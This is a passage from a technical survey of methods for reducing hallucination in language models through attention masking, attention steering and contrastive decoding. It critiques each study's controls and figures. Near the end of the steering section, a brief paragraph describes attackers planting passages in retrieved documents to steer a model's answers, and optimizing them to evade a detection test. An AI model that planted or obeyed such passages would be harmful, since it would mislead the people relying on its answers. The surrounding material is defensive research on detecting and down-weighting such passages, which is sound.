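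Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, extended the method to documents with pictures, where a model can't simply copy the answer from the text. They scored each head by its attention from the question to the evidence, minus its attention when the question was only "N/A". In Qwen3-VL-8B, the top 5 percent of heads by this score were 58 heads for each type of evidence. They combined the heads found for four types and disabled them on two tests of question answering over long documents.

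| Disabled heads | MMLongBench-Doc | SlideVQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 71.2 |
| Random heads | 32.2 | 52.6 |
| Retrieval heads | 5.7 | 8.9 |

Random heads account for about a third of each drop, so a study without this control would have overstated the importance of the retrieval heads. Two further controls on simpler retrieval tasks support the main result. Disabling random heads from the same layers did less damage than disabling the retrieval heads. Blocking only the retrieval heads' connections from the evidence to the question and answer still did substantial damage.

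Disabling the heads only while the model wrote its answer had a much weaker effect than disabling them from the start. This is consistent with the indirect route through the question's tokens, which could already have contained information from the evidence when the answer began.

On four tests of reasoning about images, accuracy fell by an average of 24 points when the model answered directly and 39 points when it reasoned step by step. Some replies contained invented evidence. On a thermodynamics problem, the model instead wrote that there was "Not enough information provided", although the prompt included the diagram it needed. Abstaining was still sensible, because the model could no longer find that evidence. Li and colleagues did not count how often the model abstained and how often it invented evidence, so their accuracy figures don't measure hallucination.

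### Hiding an image

In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) hid image tokens to produce hallucinations. They needed examples of bad answers to train a model against, and reasoned that a model without the picture would fall back on what its training made likely. They hid each image token of LLaVA 1.6 at random, with a probability of 99 percent. This strong masking worked best, probably because the model encodes the same parts of a picture several times. Hiding half the image tokens may therefore hide very little of the image.

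In their printed example, the model correctly identified a parking meter when nothing was masked, but it began to invent content as the mask grew and continued even when the mask covered the whole image. When the researchers added visual noise to the picture instead, the replies tended to mention that it was blurry. Unlike masking, noise leaves evidence in the image that something is wrong with it.

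The procedure also discouraged the model from abstaining. Amirloo and colleagues gave it the beginning of each sentence from a correct answer and let it write only the rest, partly to avoid generic replies about a missing image. A sentence that has begun to describe an object is unlikely to end by saying that no image is visible. The experiment therefore shows that masking can lead a model to invent plausible details, but not how often a model would invent objects if it wrote the whole answer itself.

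### Disabling whole layers

Li, Chi and colleagues (2024) disabled attention more broadly in *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate*. They set the output of every head in one layer to zero, so the layer moved no information between positions. The vector at each position still passed on to the next layer, because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. They tried this on eight to ten layers in each of four open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the answers were true.

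The effect depended on the depth of the disabled layer. Disabling layer 3 of LLaMA 2 7B raised its accuracy by about 2 points on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Disabling layer 13 of the 18 in Gemma 2B raised its accuracy by about 4 points on 500 questions from HaluEval, another test. Disabling layer 12 or layer 16 of the 32 in LLaMA 2 lowered its accuracy sharply. The researchers suggest that some early and late layers carry hallucinated content, while middle layers may contain factual knowledge. Mistral 7B did not improve with any layer disabled.

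The losses in the middle layers fit Geva and colleagues' finding that the last position collects facts about the subject in the middle and upper layers. The gains are less convincing. If a researcher tries eight or more layers and highlights the best, some will probably look better by chance, and a gain of 4 points on 500 questions is only 20 answers. The scoring may also have favored vague answers. When asked where all roads lead, the unmodified Gemma 2B answered "to the same dead end", in effect, which was scored as false. With layer 8 disabled, it answered that they lead to different destinations, which was scored as true. An operator would need to choose the layer on one set of questions and confirm the gain on another before relying on it.

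### Checking answers with the question hidden

Researchers can also use an attention mask to study how a model represents the truth of an answer it has already given. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal vectors whether the answer is a hallucination. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated where the probe's information comes from, using 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions.

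For a question such as "What is the capital of South Carolina?", Luo and colleagues hid the tokens for "South Carolina" and "capital" from all later positions, in every layer up to the one the probe read. They kept the answer's text the same, so only the probe's classification of it could change. They called the case question-anchored if the classification flipped and answer-anchored if it didn't. This tests whether the probe's classification depends on the question, but not whether the model needed the question to write the answer.

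The flipped cases must show a large change in the probe's output, because that is how the researchers selected them. The output hardly moved in the other cases, which is more informative. Two further tests support the division. Hiding random question tokens had almost no effect. When the researchers removed the question and ran the network on the answer alone, the probe's output shifted substantially for question-anchored cases and stayed nearly the same for answer-anchored cases, where the probe was apparently judging the answer's own wording or content.

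Question-anchored answers were more often correct, and on one test that recorded popularity, they tended to be about better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model's internal signal of truth depends on the question when the model knows the fact, and on patterns in the answer when it does not. Part of the difference in accuracy could come from the sorting rule. If hiding the question mostly changes the probe's verdicts to "hallucination", then the answers whose verdicts flip are mostly ones the probe first judged true, which would be more accurate anyway.

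The division was still useful for detecting hallucinations. A classifier could predict from the unmasked vectors which group a case belonged to, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 in the three models reported. Luo and colleagues used this prediction to combine two specialized probes. For Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the combination raised the AUROC for detecting hallucinations from 0.70 with an ordinary probe to 0.75. Adjusting the attention from answer to question according to the predicted group raised it to 0.79. The adjustment applied only while the probe checked the answer, so it improved detection but did not stop the model from writing false answers.

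### Errors caused by the mask itself

A model can make more errors on a long prompt even when a mask hides only irrelevant text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the information needed for a problem and the question about it, then masked that text without changing the position numbers of the rest. The models could read only what they would have read in a short prompt, but they did substantially worse than on the short prompt. Du, Tian and colleagues concluded that length alone harms a model, even without distraction.

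Liu tested this explanation by adding the condition in which the same irrelevant text stays visible. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. The irrelevant text consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last column compares the probability of the correct code in 32,000-token prompts filled with numbers to its probability in a short prompt, and gives the median.

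| Text around the evidence | Correct answers | Probability relative to a short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler, visible | 96–99% | 99.6% |
| Neutral filler, masked | 48–54% | 30% |
| Similar sentences, some giving a different code | 11–21% | 0.9% |

(The accuracy range for similar sentences covers prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.)

With the number filler, masking lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the filler visible did not lower it at all. Distance alone can't explain the loss, because the visible filler put the evidence just as far from the question. Missing text alone can't explain it either, because a short prompt without filler worked. The errors appeared only when distance and missing text combined to leave a long run of position numbers with no readable tokens. Liu points out that models never encounter such gaps in training. The mask left the first tokens of the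 prompt visible, so the loss did not come from hiding the tokens where heads often put spare attention.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, masking reduced the probability of the correct code to between 67 and 90 percent of what it was with a short prompt. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent without filler, 57.5 percent with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and 53.9 percent with that text masked. Visible blank space of the same length lowered the score to 36.0 percent.

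Liu also repeated Du and colleagues' masked test on MMLU with two other models, whose scores fell by 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. Liu did not compare this with visible text of the same length, so the gap in position numbers may explain all or only part of the loss. Length itself could still harm reasoning. For retrieval, the evidence suggests that the mask causes the loss, but this evidence comes from one artificial task and models with at most 3 billion parameters.

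This affects tests that mask a long document to see whether an answer depended on it. If the answer becomes false, the model may have lost evidence it needed, or the gap in positions may have disrupted it. Deleting the document and renumbering the remaining text removes the gap. If the experiment requires a mask, the researcher can mask an irrelevant passage of the same length in the same place as a control, to measure how much the gap alone disrupts the model.

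Liu's results also suggest that hiding text is most worthwhile when the text contradicts the correct answer. Removing neutral text would have barely improved accuracy on the retrieval task. But in prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, models answered 97 to 100 percent of questions correctly when no sentence gave a rival code, and only 25 to 52 percent when at least one did. Hiding a short rival sentence should therefore prevent most of the errors, although Liu did not test this. The operator must also know which sentence is false, because hiding the true one would leave the model with only the wrong code.

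## Turning attention up or down to reduce hallucination

An attention mask hides a passage from an attention head completely. Attention steering instead adds a finite number to the head's attention scores for the passage, so that the head gives it more or less weight. Researchers have used steering to make models rely more on a supplied text, or less on text that seems false or damaged.

### The effect of a finite bias

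Adding b to a position's attention score before the softmax multiplies its weight relative to every other position by e^b, just as adding a logit bias of b multiplies a token's probability relative to every other token by e^b.

The head in the earlier example has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the odds of the first weight are 1.5 (0.6/0.4). A bias of −1.79, or −ln 6, divides these odds by six, to 0.25.

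| Position | Weight | Weight after bias | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6 |

The second and third positions keep their ratio of three to one and share the remaining 0.8. The head's output falls from 7.2 to 4.4, whereas blocking the first position would lower it to 3.0.

The effect of a fixed bias on a whole passage varies widely between heads, depending on how much attention each head already gives the passage. A bias of +1 raises a 1 percent share of attention to 2.7 percent, but a 50 percent share to 73 percent. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, therefore choose a target share for each head and solve for the bias that reaches it. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) instead caps the bias, which is simpler. With a cap of 4, settings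 of 4, 8 and 10 produced identical driving paths.

An operator can't tell from this algebra which words the model will write, because later layers transform the head's output. Editing one head makes a wanted answer more likely if the edit moves the head's output in a helpful direction and not too far, as He and colleagues prove, but an operator usually can't check that condition in advance.

Some newer models, such as Qwen3.5, combine ordinary attention with layers that have no softmax weights for the bias to adjust. These layers write each token into a running memory, so He and colleagues instead change how strongly the chosen tokens enter that memory.

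### A feedback loop for the supplied text

*COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) raises a model's attention to a supplied text only when the model seems likely to write something the text doesn't support. The system repeats four steps as the model writes.

1. For each head, it measures the share of attention that the newest position gives to the supplied text, and converts that share to log-odds. A share of 20 percent becomes −1.4.
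2. It computes the average, spread and change of each head's score over the last 4, 8 and 16 tokens. For the 1,024 heads of LLaMA-2-7B, this produces 9,216 numbers. A classifier built from many small decision trees turns them into a probability that the model is hallucinating.
3. It smooths this probability and compares it with a threshold. A PID controller, a feedback rule common in industrial machinery, then sets a steering strength between 0 and 1. Such controllers can respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change, though the default settings here ignore the last of these.
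4. In each layer of the network's upper half, it picks 16 heads, divides the strength among them and adds each head's part to its scores for the supplied text. The bias affects the next token.

Sahay and colleagues say they target heads that underuse the text, but their selection formula combines a head's importance to the classifier with a bonus for attending to the text more than other heads in its layer.

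The hallucination rate fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points across seven pairings of a model and a test. The smallest reduction was for Qwen2.5-7B on XSum, which tests one-sentence summaries of news articles. The largest was for the same model on HaluEval and for LLaMA-2-13B on RAGTruth, which tests answers based on a source.

In every case, the baseline was the same model without steering. Sahay and colleagues don't report the absolute rates, which makes the size of the benefit hard to judge. A drop of 5.8 points from 10 percent would remove more than half of the hallucinations, while the same drop from 60 percent would remove about a tenth. The researchers also list three other baselines, including the same bias applied to randomly chosen heads, but give no results for any of the three.

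The random-head comparison matters because the edits are small. According to the paper's formula, 16 heads share a total strength of at most 1, so the average bias in a layer is at most about 0.06. That raises the supplied text's attention odds in a typical head by only 6 percent. Small changes in hundreds of heads may add up, but the published results don't show how much of the effect comes from choosing the right heads rather than from biasing any heads at all.

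A second measure, the number of unsupported passages per 100 tokens, fell by 11 to 22 percent. A passage counted as unsupported only if it shared no phrase of three to five words with the source and failed a fact check, so the measure could miss a false sentence assembled from copied phrases.

### When to edit, and which heads

Two other methods differ in when they intervene. *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) intervenes when a piece of output looks suspicious, and has the model write that piece again. *ART*, or Attention Replacement Technique (Luo, Quan and colleagues, 2026), applies its edit all the time.

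| | COMPASS | Guided Attention Map Editing | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High predicted risk during writing | Low score for a finished chunk of eight tokens | None |
| Heads changed | 16 in each layer of the upper half | Those that most affect the classifier's score | The most uniform tenth in the first two layers |
| Edit | More attention to the supplied text | More or less attention to the text, depending on the head | Attention pattern copied from other heads |
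| Outcome measured | Reduction in hallucination rate | Summaries without hallucinations, correct answers | Accuracy on benchmarks |

In Guided Attention Map Editing, a linear classifier scores each generated chunk by comparing how much each head attends to the source text and to the model's own output. If the score is too low, the model discards the chunk and generates it again with a bias on attention. The classifier's gradient determines whether the bias makes each head attend to the source text more or less. Because the classifier is linear, the bias shifts a given head in the same direction for every chunk.

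The i-th input token receives a bias equal to the strength divided by i, so the bias shrinks with position. At a strength of 2, in a head the method turns up, the bias multiplies the first token's relative weight by 7.4, the tenth token's by 1.2 and the hundredth token's by 1.02. The edit therefore acts mostly on the opening of the input. News articles usually state their main facts early, which may explain why this bias did better on XSum than a uniform bias on the whole text.

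Editing raised the share of Llama2-7B's XSum summaries with no hallucination from 49.0 to 59.0 percent. When Wang and colleagues pushed all heads in the same direction, the figure was 53.9 percent, so choosing a direction for each head accounted for about half of the gain. On one other summarization test and two question-answering tests, the improvement was only 2 to 3 points. When the researchers reused the classifier on Phi3-mini, whose heads may have quite different roles, the gain on XSum fell to 1.9 points.

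GPT-4o labelled the chunks used to train the classifier and also judged the final summaries. If GPT-4o misjudged certain kinds of sentence, the classifier could have learned to favour them, and GPT-4o would then have scored the result as an improvement.

An earlier method, Lookback Lens, achieved much of the benefit on XSum without editing attention. It samples several versions of each chunk and keeps the one its classifier scores highest. It reached 58.3 percent on XSum and did slightly better than the attention edit on a set of search questions. However, it took 18.9 seconds per summary, compared with 2.7 for the attention edit.

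When the edit strength exceeded 2, the model wrote nonsense. An overly strict threshold also lowered accuracy, because the model rewrote chunks that were already correct.

ART changes heads that spread their attention almost evenly over all preceding tokens, rather than directing attention to a supplied text. The theory is that such heads fail to pick out what matters. ART replaces their attention weights with those of a head in the same layer that attends mostly to neighbouring tokens, or with the average of several such heads. Each altered head keeps its own value vectors.

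ART raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 points across seven models. The largest gain on TruthfulQA was 3.4 points, for Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama3.1-8B hardly changed on that test, and Llama2-7B lost 1.3 points on commonsense questions. Luo and colleagues measured correct answers to multiple-choice and mathematics questions, so the gains could reflect better reasoning and don't mean the models would fabricate less in free text. Beam search, a standard decoding method that develops several candidate answers in parallel, came within about a point of ART on each of three tests with two Llama models.

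Reversing the swap by giving Qwen2.5-7B's local heads uniform attention cut its TruthfulQA accuracy from 51.2 percent to zero. The model clearly depends on those local heads, but this doesn't show that more of them would help. When Luo and colleagues copied patterns from heads with scattered attention instead of local ones, accuracy was higher in four of six comparisons. The small gains may therefore come from disturbing redundant heads and have little to do with attending to nearby words.

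### Turning down passages judged unreliable

Increasing attention to a supplied text makes an answer more faithful to it, but not more factual if the text is wrong. An operator who retrieves several documents could instead reduce attention to the ones that seem unreliable. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this using a credibility score for each document. It rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, multiplies each token's attention weight by its document's score, and divides the results by their sum. A rescaled score of 0.5 is equivalent to a bias of −0.69, and a score of 0 to an attention mask.

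They apply this only to heads that spread misinformation. To find these heads, they take 100 questions with a document known to be false, hide that document from one head at a time, and record how far the probability of the false answer falls. They then edit the heads that produce the largest falls.

In the main test, the model received four Wikipedia passages and one generated news article supporting a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. For the last two columns, GPT-3.5 scored the documents, and "deletion" means removing those that scored below a threshold.

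| Model | No false article | False article, no defence | Steering, perfect scores | Steering, GPT-3.5 scores | Deletion, GPT-3.5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 27.6 | 10.5 | 29.1 | 23.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama2-13B | 28.9 | 11.9 | 33.6 | 25.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 33.1 | 16.0 | 36.9 | 30.7 | 26.6 |

With perfect scores, steering raised performance above its level before the false articles were added. Deng and colleagues suspect that the false articles revealed some of the correct answers. One said that the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics "was not Roentgen, but Einstein", which includes the correct answer, Roentgen.

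With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the models kept 61 to 70 percent of that improvement on Natural Questions and 88 to 97 percent on TriviaQA. Deletion, which uses the same scores but doesn't change the attention heads, came within 1.4 to 4.1 points of steering on Natural Questions. Most of the protection therefore came from the judge's ability to identify the false article.

A judge's mistakes can also do harm. If it gave the false article a 10 and each of the four true passages a 1, the rescaling would stop the edited heads from attending to any of the true passages. Even reasonable scores can cause trouble, because the rescaling always sets the lowest one to 0. Among five accurate documents with scores of 8, 9, 9, 10 and 10, the edited heads would give the first no attention.

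Other defences also depend on a judge of credibility. *CrEst* (2025) redistributes attention according to its own estimate of each document's credibility. *ReliableRAG* (2026) selects chains of reasoning instead of editing attention, and it treats the results obtained using perfect credibility scores as an upper bound on what a real evaluator can achieve.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) removes passages that draw an unusually large share of the model's attention, because passages planted by an attacker tend to do so when they steer the answer. Attackers who optimized their passages against this test could partly hide the signal. The method might also remove a legitimate passage if it was the only relevant one in the set.

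*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* runs the model twice. In the first run, the model quotes the parts of the prompt where the user pushes an answer and the parts that contain relevant information. In the second, the system turns attention down for the parts that push an answer and up for the parts with relevant information. When He and colleagues replaced the chosen tokens with the same number of random ones on Qwen3.5-9B, the gap between following the information and following the user shrank from 54.1 to 11.8 points, so the method depends on choosing the right tokens.

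The model was judging the text's role rather than its truth. In the hardest condition, the user insisted on one false answer and the supplied passage supported a different false answer. A reply counted as a success if it gave the passage's answer. Steering raised the share of successes from 44.0 to 58.2 percent and cut agreement with the user from 22.5 to 5.5 percent. Combined, the two false answers fell only from 66.5 to 63.7 percent of replies. The method mostly replaced the user's false answer with the passage's, which is what He and colleagues had designed the test to reward.

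### When turning attention down fails

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested suppressing attention to a false claim in the user's message. The user states a belief and asks whether they hold it, as in "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true, but models often answer no when X is false. In all ten models tested, attention to the false claim was higher when the model answered incorrectly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine.

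Nguyen and Salim therefore tried weakening the attention from the answer to the claim by adding a bias of between −0.5 and −4 in every head. They chose the best strength for each model on 50 questions and measured its effect on other questions. The table shows the percentage of beliefs that each model confirmed correctly, averaged over true and false claims.

| Model | No bias | Best bias |
|---|---|---|
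| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.9 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 88.1 | 89.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 57.7 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1 | 37.7 |

Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly improved. Several models started too high to improve much, but that can't explain the results for the three Qwen models that started below 65 percent. The bias may not have helped them because it changed only the answer's attention to the claim, so the claim's content could still reach the answer through the other words of the prompt. In Qwen 3.5, the content may also have reached the answer through the memory layers, which a softmax bias doesn't control.

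Telling the models in the prompt that their job was not fact-checking worked much better, raising average accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 percent for "believe" and three similar expressions. The models could do the task but had misinterpreted the question. High attention to the claim was probably more a sign of this misinterpretation than its cause, at least in most of the models.

The task also rewards a model for disregarding the truth, so even the one success is not a reduction in hallucination. When Nguyen and Salim asked Llama 3.1 8B whether the same false claims were true, the bias lowered its accuracy from 83 to 80 percent.

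*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typing error such as "expkains" breaks a familiar word into rare fragments, which attract a disproportionate share of attention. The researchers tried to suppress this excess attention in Llama-3.1-8B by reducing attention to each token according to how far its internal vector lay from the average. Accuracy fell on every task, by up to 31 points on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

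Part of that loss may come from the method. Under the printed formula, even a token with an exactly average vector keeps only half of its attention weight, and a correctly typed token with an unusual vector keeps less. The experiment therefore weakened attention to much of the correctly typed text as well as to the typing errors.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the fragments matter. Zhu and colleagues ran each GSM8K problem with and without typing errors, then copied the attention pattern, the word content or both from the clean run into the run with errors. The table shows the percentage of the lost accuracy that each change recovered. A negative figure means accuracy fell further.

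| Restored from the clean run | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41 | −25 | −59 |
| Word content only | 56 | 25 | −27 |
| Both | 71 | 54 | 45 |

(With 100 problems per cell, only Llama's result for word content alone and the results for both together are clearly positive. A fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not clearly recover under any condition, but it had lost only 14 points to begin with.)

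Even a perfect attention pattern did not help while the words stayed damaged, because the heads retrieved incorrect content from the positions they correctly attended to. Turning down attention to the damaged fragments does not help either, because they still carry a partial clue to the original word, and suppressing them removes that clue without supplying the word. In a mathematics problem, a quantity often appears only once, so no other part of the text can replace it. When an error hit a number, 77 percent of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33 percent when it hit only other words. Errors in an irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while errors in the relevant text lowered it by 21.

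With less attention on the false article, Deng and colleagues' models still had four other passages that could contain the answer, as well as what they had learned in training. An operator who wants to suppress a doubtful passage should therefore first check that the model can find the same information elsewhere.

Restoring the original text is the effective repair for damaged text. When Zhu and colleagues put back the exact tokens of the damaged words, all four models returned to their normal accuracy. An automatic corrector that saw only the damaged text recovered the right word 67 to 70 percent of the time, but didn't significantly improve the models' accuracy in any of eight tests. Mistyped numbers are especially hard to correct because they usually still look like valid numbers.

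## Correcting token scores against a weakened run of the model

Contrastive decoding computes a new logit bias for every token at every step, whereas a constant bias stays the same for every question. It runs the model twice, once normally and once with a deliberate handicap, such as a missing document or disabled attention heads. Tokens that lose probability under the handicap get a positive bias, and tokens that gain probability get a negative one. The idea is that the handicapped model hallucinates more, so subtracting its scores from those of the normal run should remove hallucinations.

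### The contrastive score

Huang gives a general form of the score for a token w:

score(w) = a log p₊(w) − b log p₋(w)

Here p₊ is the token's probability in the normal run, p₋ is its probability in the weakened run, and a and b are weights. A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. Many methods set a to 1 + α and b to α, which is the same as adding a bias of α log(p₊/p₋) to the token's original logit. The table shows the calculation for three tokens with a = 2 and b = 1.

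| Token | Normal run | Weakened run | Bias | p₊²/p₋ | After contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.18 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.1 | +1.39 | 1.60 | 0.78 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In the softmax, each score becomes p₊²/p₋, and the last column gives its share of their sum, 2.05. The model originally preferred the first token, but the contrast makes the second almost four times as likely. The formula favors any token that depends on whatever the handicap removed, so it helps if the second token begins a correct answer that the handicapped model couldn't produce, but does harm if that token comes from a false document that only the normal run had access to.

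The damage must also be of the right kind. If it is so severe that the weakened run gives every token the same probability, p₋ drops out and the formula squares p₊, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. The contrast then makes sampling less random but adds no information about which answer is right.

Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding in 2022 to make text more fluent and coherent, using a smaller model for the weaker prediction. DExperts, the 2021 method for avoiding toxic text, had already subtracted one model's logits from another's. Most later methods for reducing hallucination use a single model for both predictions. At each step, the software combines the scores from the two runs, chooses a token and adds it to the text in both. A full second run roughly doubles the computation.

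### The plausibility cut-off

A ratio of two very small probabilities can be huge. Suppose a fourth token has a probability of one in a thousand in the normal run and one in ten million in the weakened run. Its value of p₊²/p₋ is 10, so the contrast would raise this unlikely token's probability to about 83 percent.

Most methods therefore apply a token mask first. They keep a token only if

p₊(w) ≥ β × (the highest p₊ of any token)

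With the common setting β = 0.1, the threshold in the example is 0.05, which removes the fourth token and keeps the other three.

This cut-off changes the output even without a contrast. If the most likely token has a probability above 1/(1 + β), or about 91 percent when β is 0.1, no other token can reach the threshold, so sampling must choose that token, as greedy decoding would. Comparing plain sampling with a contrastive method that uses a cut-off therefore measures the combined effect of the contrast and the cut-off.

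### Removing the supplied text

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes context-aware decoding, in which the weakened run leaves out the document the model was meant to use. In the paper's example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers "Two" when asked how many the country has won, partly because its training data is out of date. Without the document, "Two" should be at least as likely, so contrasting the two runs lowers its score relative to an answer the document supports.

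The largest gains came on NQ-Swap, a test that replaces the correct answer in each document with a random name and counts that name as correct. LLaMA-30B gave the planted name 9.6 percent of the time with greedy decoding and 37.7 percent with context-aware decoding. With the original documents, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 23.8 to 34.0 percent, but the accuracy of FLAN-T5 XXL, which had been trained on those questions, fell from 85.5 to 82.5 percent.

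NQ-Swap measures faithfulness to a passage, so a model does well on it by repeating falsehoods planted in the passage. As Huang points out, if a passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the token whose probability drops most when the passage is removed, so contrasting the runs with and without the passage would favour it.

### Using an earlier layer

The weaker prediction can also come from an earlier layer in the same run. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies the model's final conversion step to that layer's vector to get an early guess at the next token. In the paper's illustration, the probability of "Seattle" stays about the same throughout the network, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", grows in the later layers. Subtracting the early guess from the final prediction therefore favours "Olympia".

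At each step, DoLa chooses the candidate layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. It then scores tokens with a and b both equal to 1. These weights make the cut-off essential, because a token's score depends only on the ratio of its probability at the final layer to its probability at the earlier one. If the two layers agreed completely, every token that passed the cut-off would have the same score. Decoding took only 1 to 8 percent longer.

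Chuang and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives percentages before and after they applied DoLa. The last column gives the percentage of answers that are both true and informative.

| Model size | True | "I have no comment" | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
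| 13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 32.4 → 44.6 |
| 33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
| 65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 19.1 → 4.8 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

The 33B model's joint score rose by 17 points while its truthfulness fell by 6. The scoring counts "I have no comment" as true but uninformative, and DoLa made the model say it much less often. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the unmodified model had no comment. With DoLa, it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the judge scored as false.

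DoLa seems to have improved the answers the 33B model gave. If every "no comment" counted as true, about 39 percent of its actual answers were true before DoLa and 53 percent after. But DoLa also seems to have in effect raised the commit-abstain margin. The model answered many more questions, and its false statements rose from 37.5 to 43.6 percent of all replies.

When Chuang and colleagues subtracted a 7B model's scores from a 33B model's, "I have no comment" rose from 38.1 to 62.7 percent of replies. The prompt had suggested that reply, and they suspect that the larger model was better at following instructions. The subtraction amplifies every difference between the two models' predictions, including differences in how often they decline to answer.

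In a control test, picking the earlier layer at random did worse than using no contrast, which supports DoLa's way of choosing that layer. But the benefit has not carried over well to newer models. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that DoLa left Llama-3-8B's joint TruthfulQA score almost unchanged, at 43.5 to 43.7 percent depending on the layers used, compared with 44.6 percent for greedy decoding.

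### Masking attention in the weaker run

Gema and colleagues create the weaker run by disabling retrieval heads, the attention heads that find and copy information from the input. An earlier experiment showed that a model without these heads invents details. In their method, only the weaker run invents details, and contrasting its token scores with those of the normal run steers the output away from them.

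DeCoRe also varies the strength of the contrast by setting α to the entropy of the normal prediction, so the correction is stronger when the prediction is less certain. For the three tokens in the first example, the entropy is 0.94, which gives nearly the same result as α = 1. For probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.11.

Gema and colleagues compared the method with greedy decoding. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The answer depends on the prompt in the first three tests, while the model has to answer from memory in the other two.

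| Test | Greedy | DeCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of XSum summaries | 47.6 | 66.1 |
| MemoTrap (ending a proverb as instructed) | 65.9 | 74.1 |
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 66.1 |
| TriviaQA | 56.6 | 56.4 |
| PopQA | 26.6 | 26.9 |

Disabling retrieval heads hides the prompt more than it hides what the model has learned, so it makes sense that the method helped with the first kind of question and hardly affected the second. Context-aware decoding scored even higher on NQ-Swap and the summaries, at 74.2 and 67.2 respectively.

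DeCoRe's TruthfulQA results show the same trade-off between answering and abstaining as DoLa's. Llama-3-8B's joint score rose from 44.6 to 53.0 percent, while its truthfulness fell from 80.7 to 79.0 percent. The 70B model's truthfulness rose slightly, but it answered "I have no comment" more often and its joint score fell from 66.5 to 49.1 percent.

In *LayerCake*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the first few layers of LLaMA 2 7B attend mostly to punctuation and the marker that begins the text, while layers 5 to 16 attend more to words that carry the meaning. They therefore made two weakened runs, one with attention to punctuation blocked in the early layers and one with attention to meaningful words blocked in the middle layers. They blocked attention only where it exceeded a threshold. The method contrasts the normal run with each weakened run and averages the two contrasts.

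When the researchers applied both masks to the question "What is the most popular sport in Japan?", the model's answer changed from "Baseball" to "Sumo". Sumo is a plausible answer from a model that has lost part of the question, and the contrast is meant to subtract this kind of error.

LayerCake beat greedy decoding on every test in the paper. It raised LLaMA 2 7B's accuracy from 41.1 to 51.1 percent on TriviaQA, and from 34.2 to 37.7 percent on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. But when the researchers blocked meaningful words in layers 17 to 27 instead, the TruthfulQA score fell to 29.5 percent, below greedy decoding. They compared layer ranges on TruthfulQA itself, so the gain there may be slightly inflated. The TriviaQA gain is more convincing, and much larger than any DeCoRe achieved on questions answered from memory.

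### Noisy images, POPE and CHAIR

The idea spread quickly to models that describe pictures, where the typical error is naming an object that isn't there. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added noise to the picture in the weakened run. The noise should make the model's output depend more on what usually appears in such scenes, so the contrast should remove objects that the model names only because they are common there.

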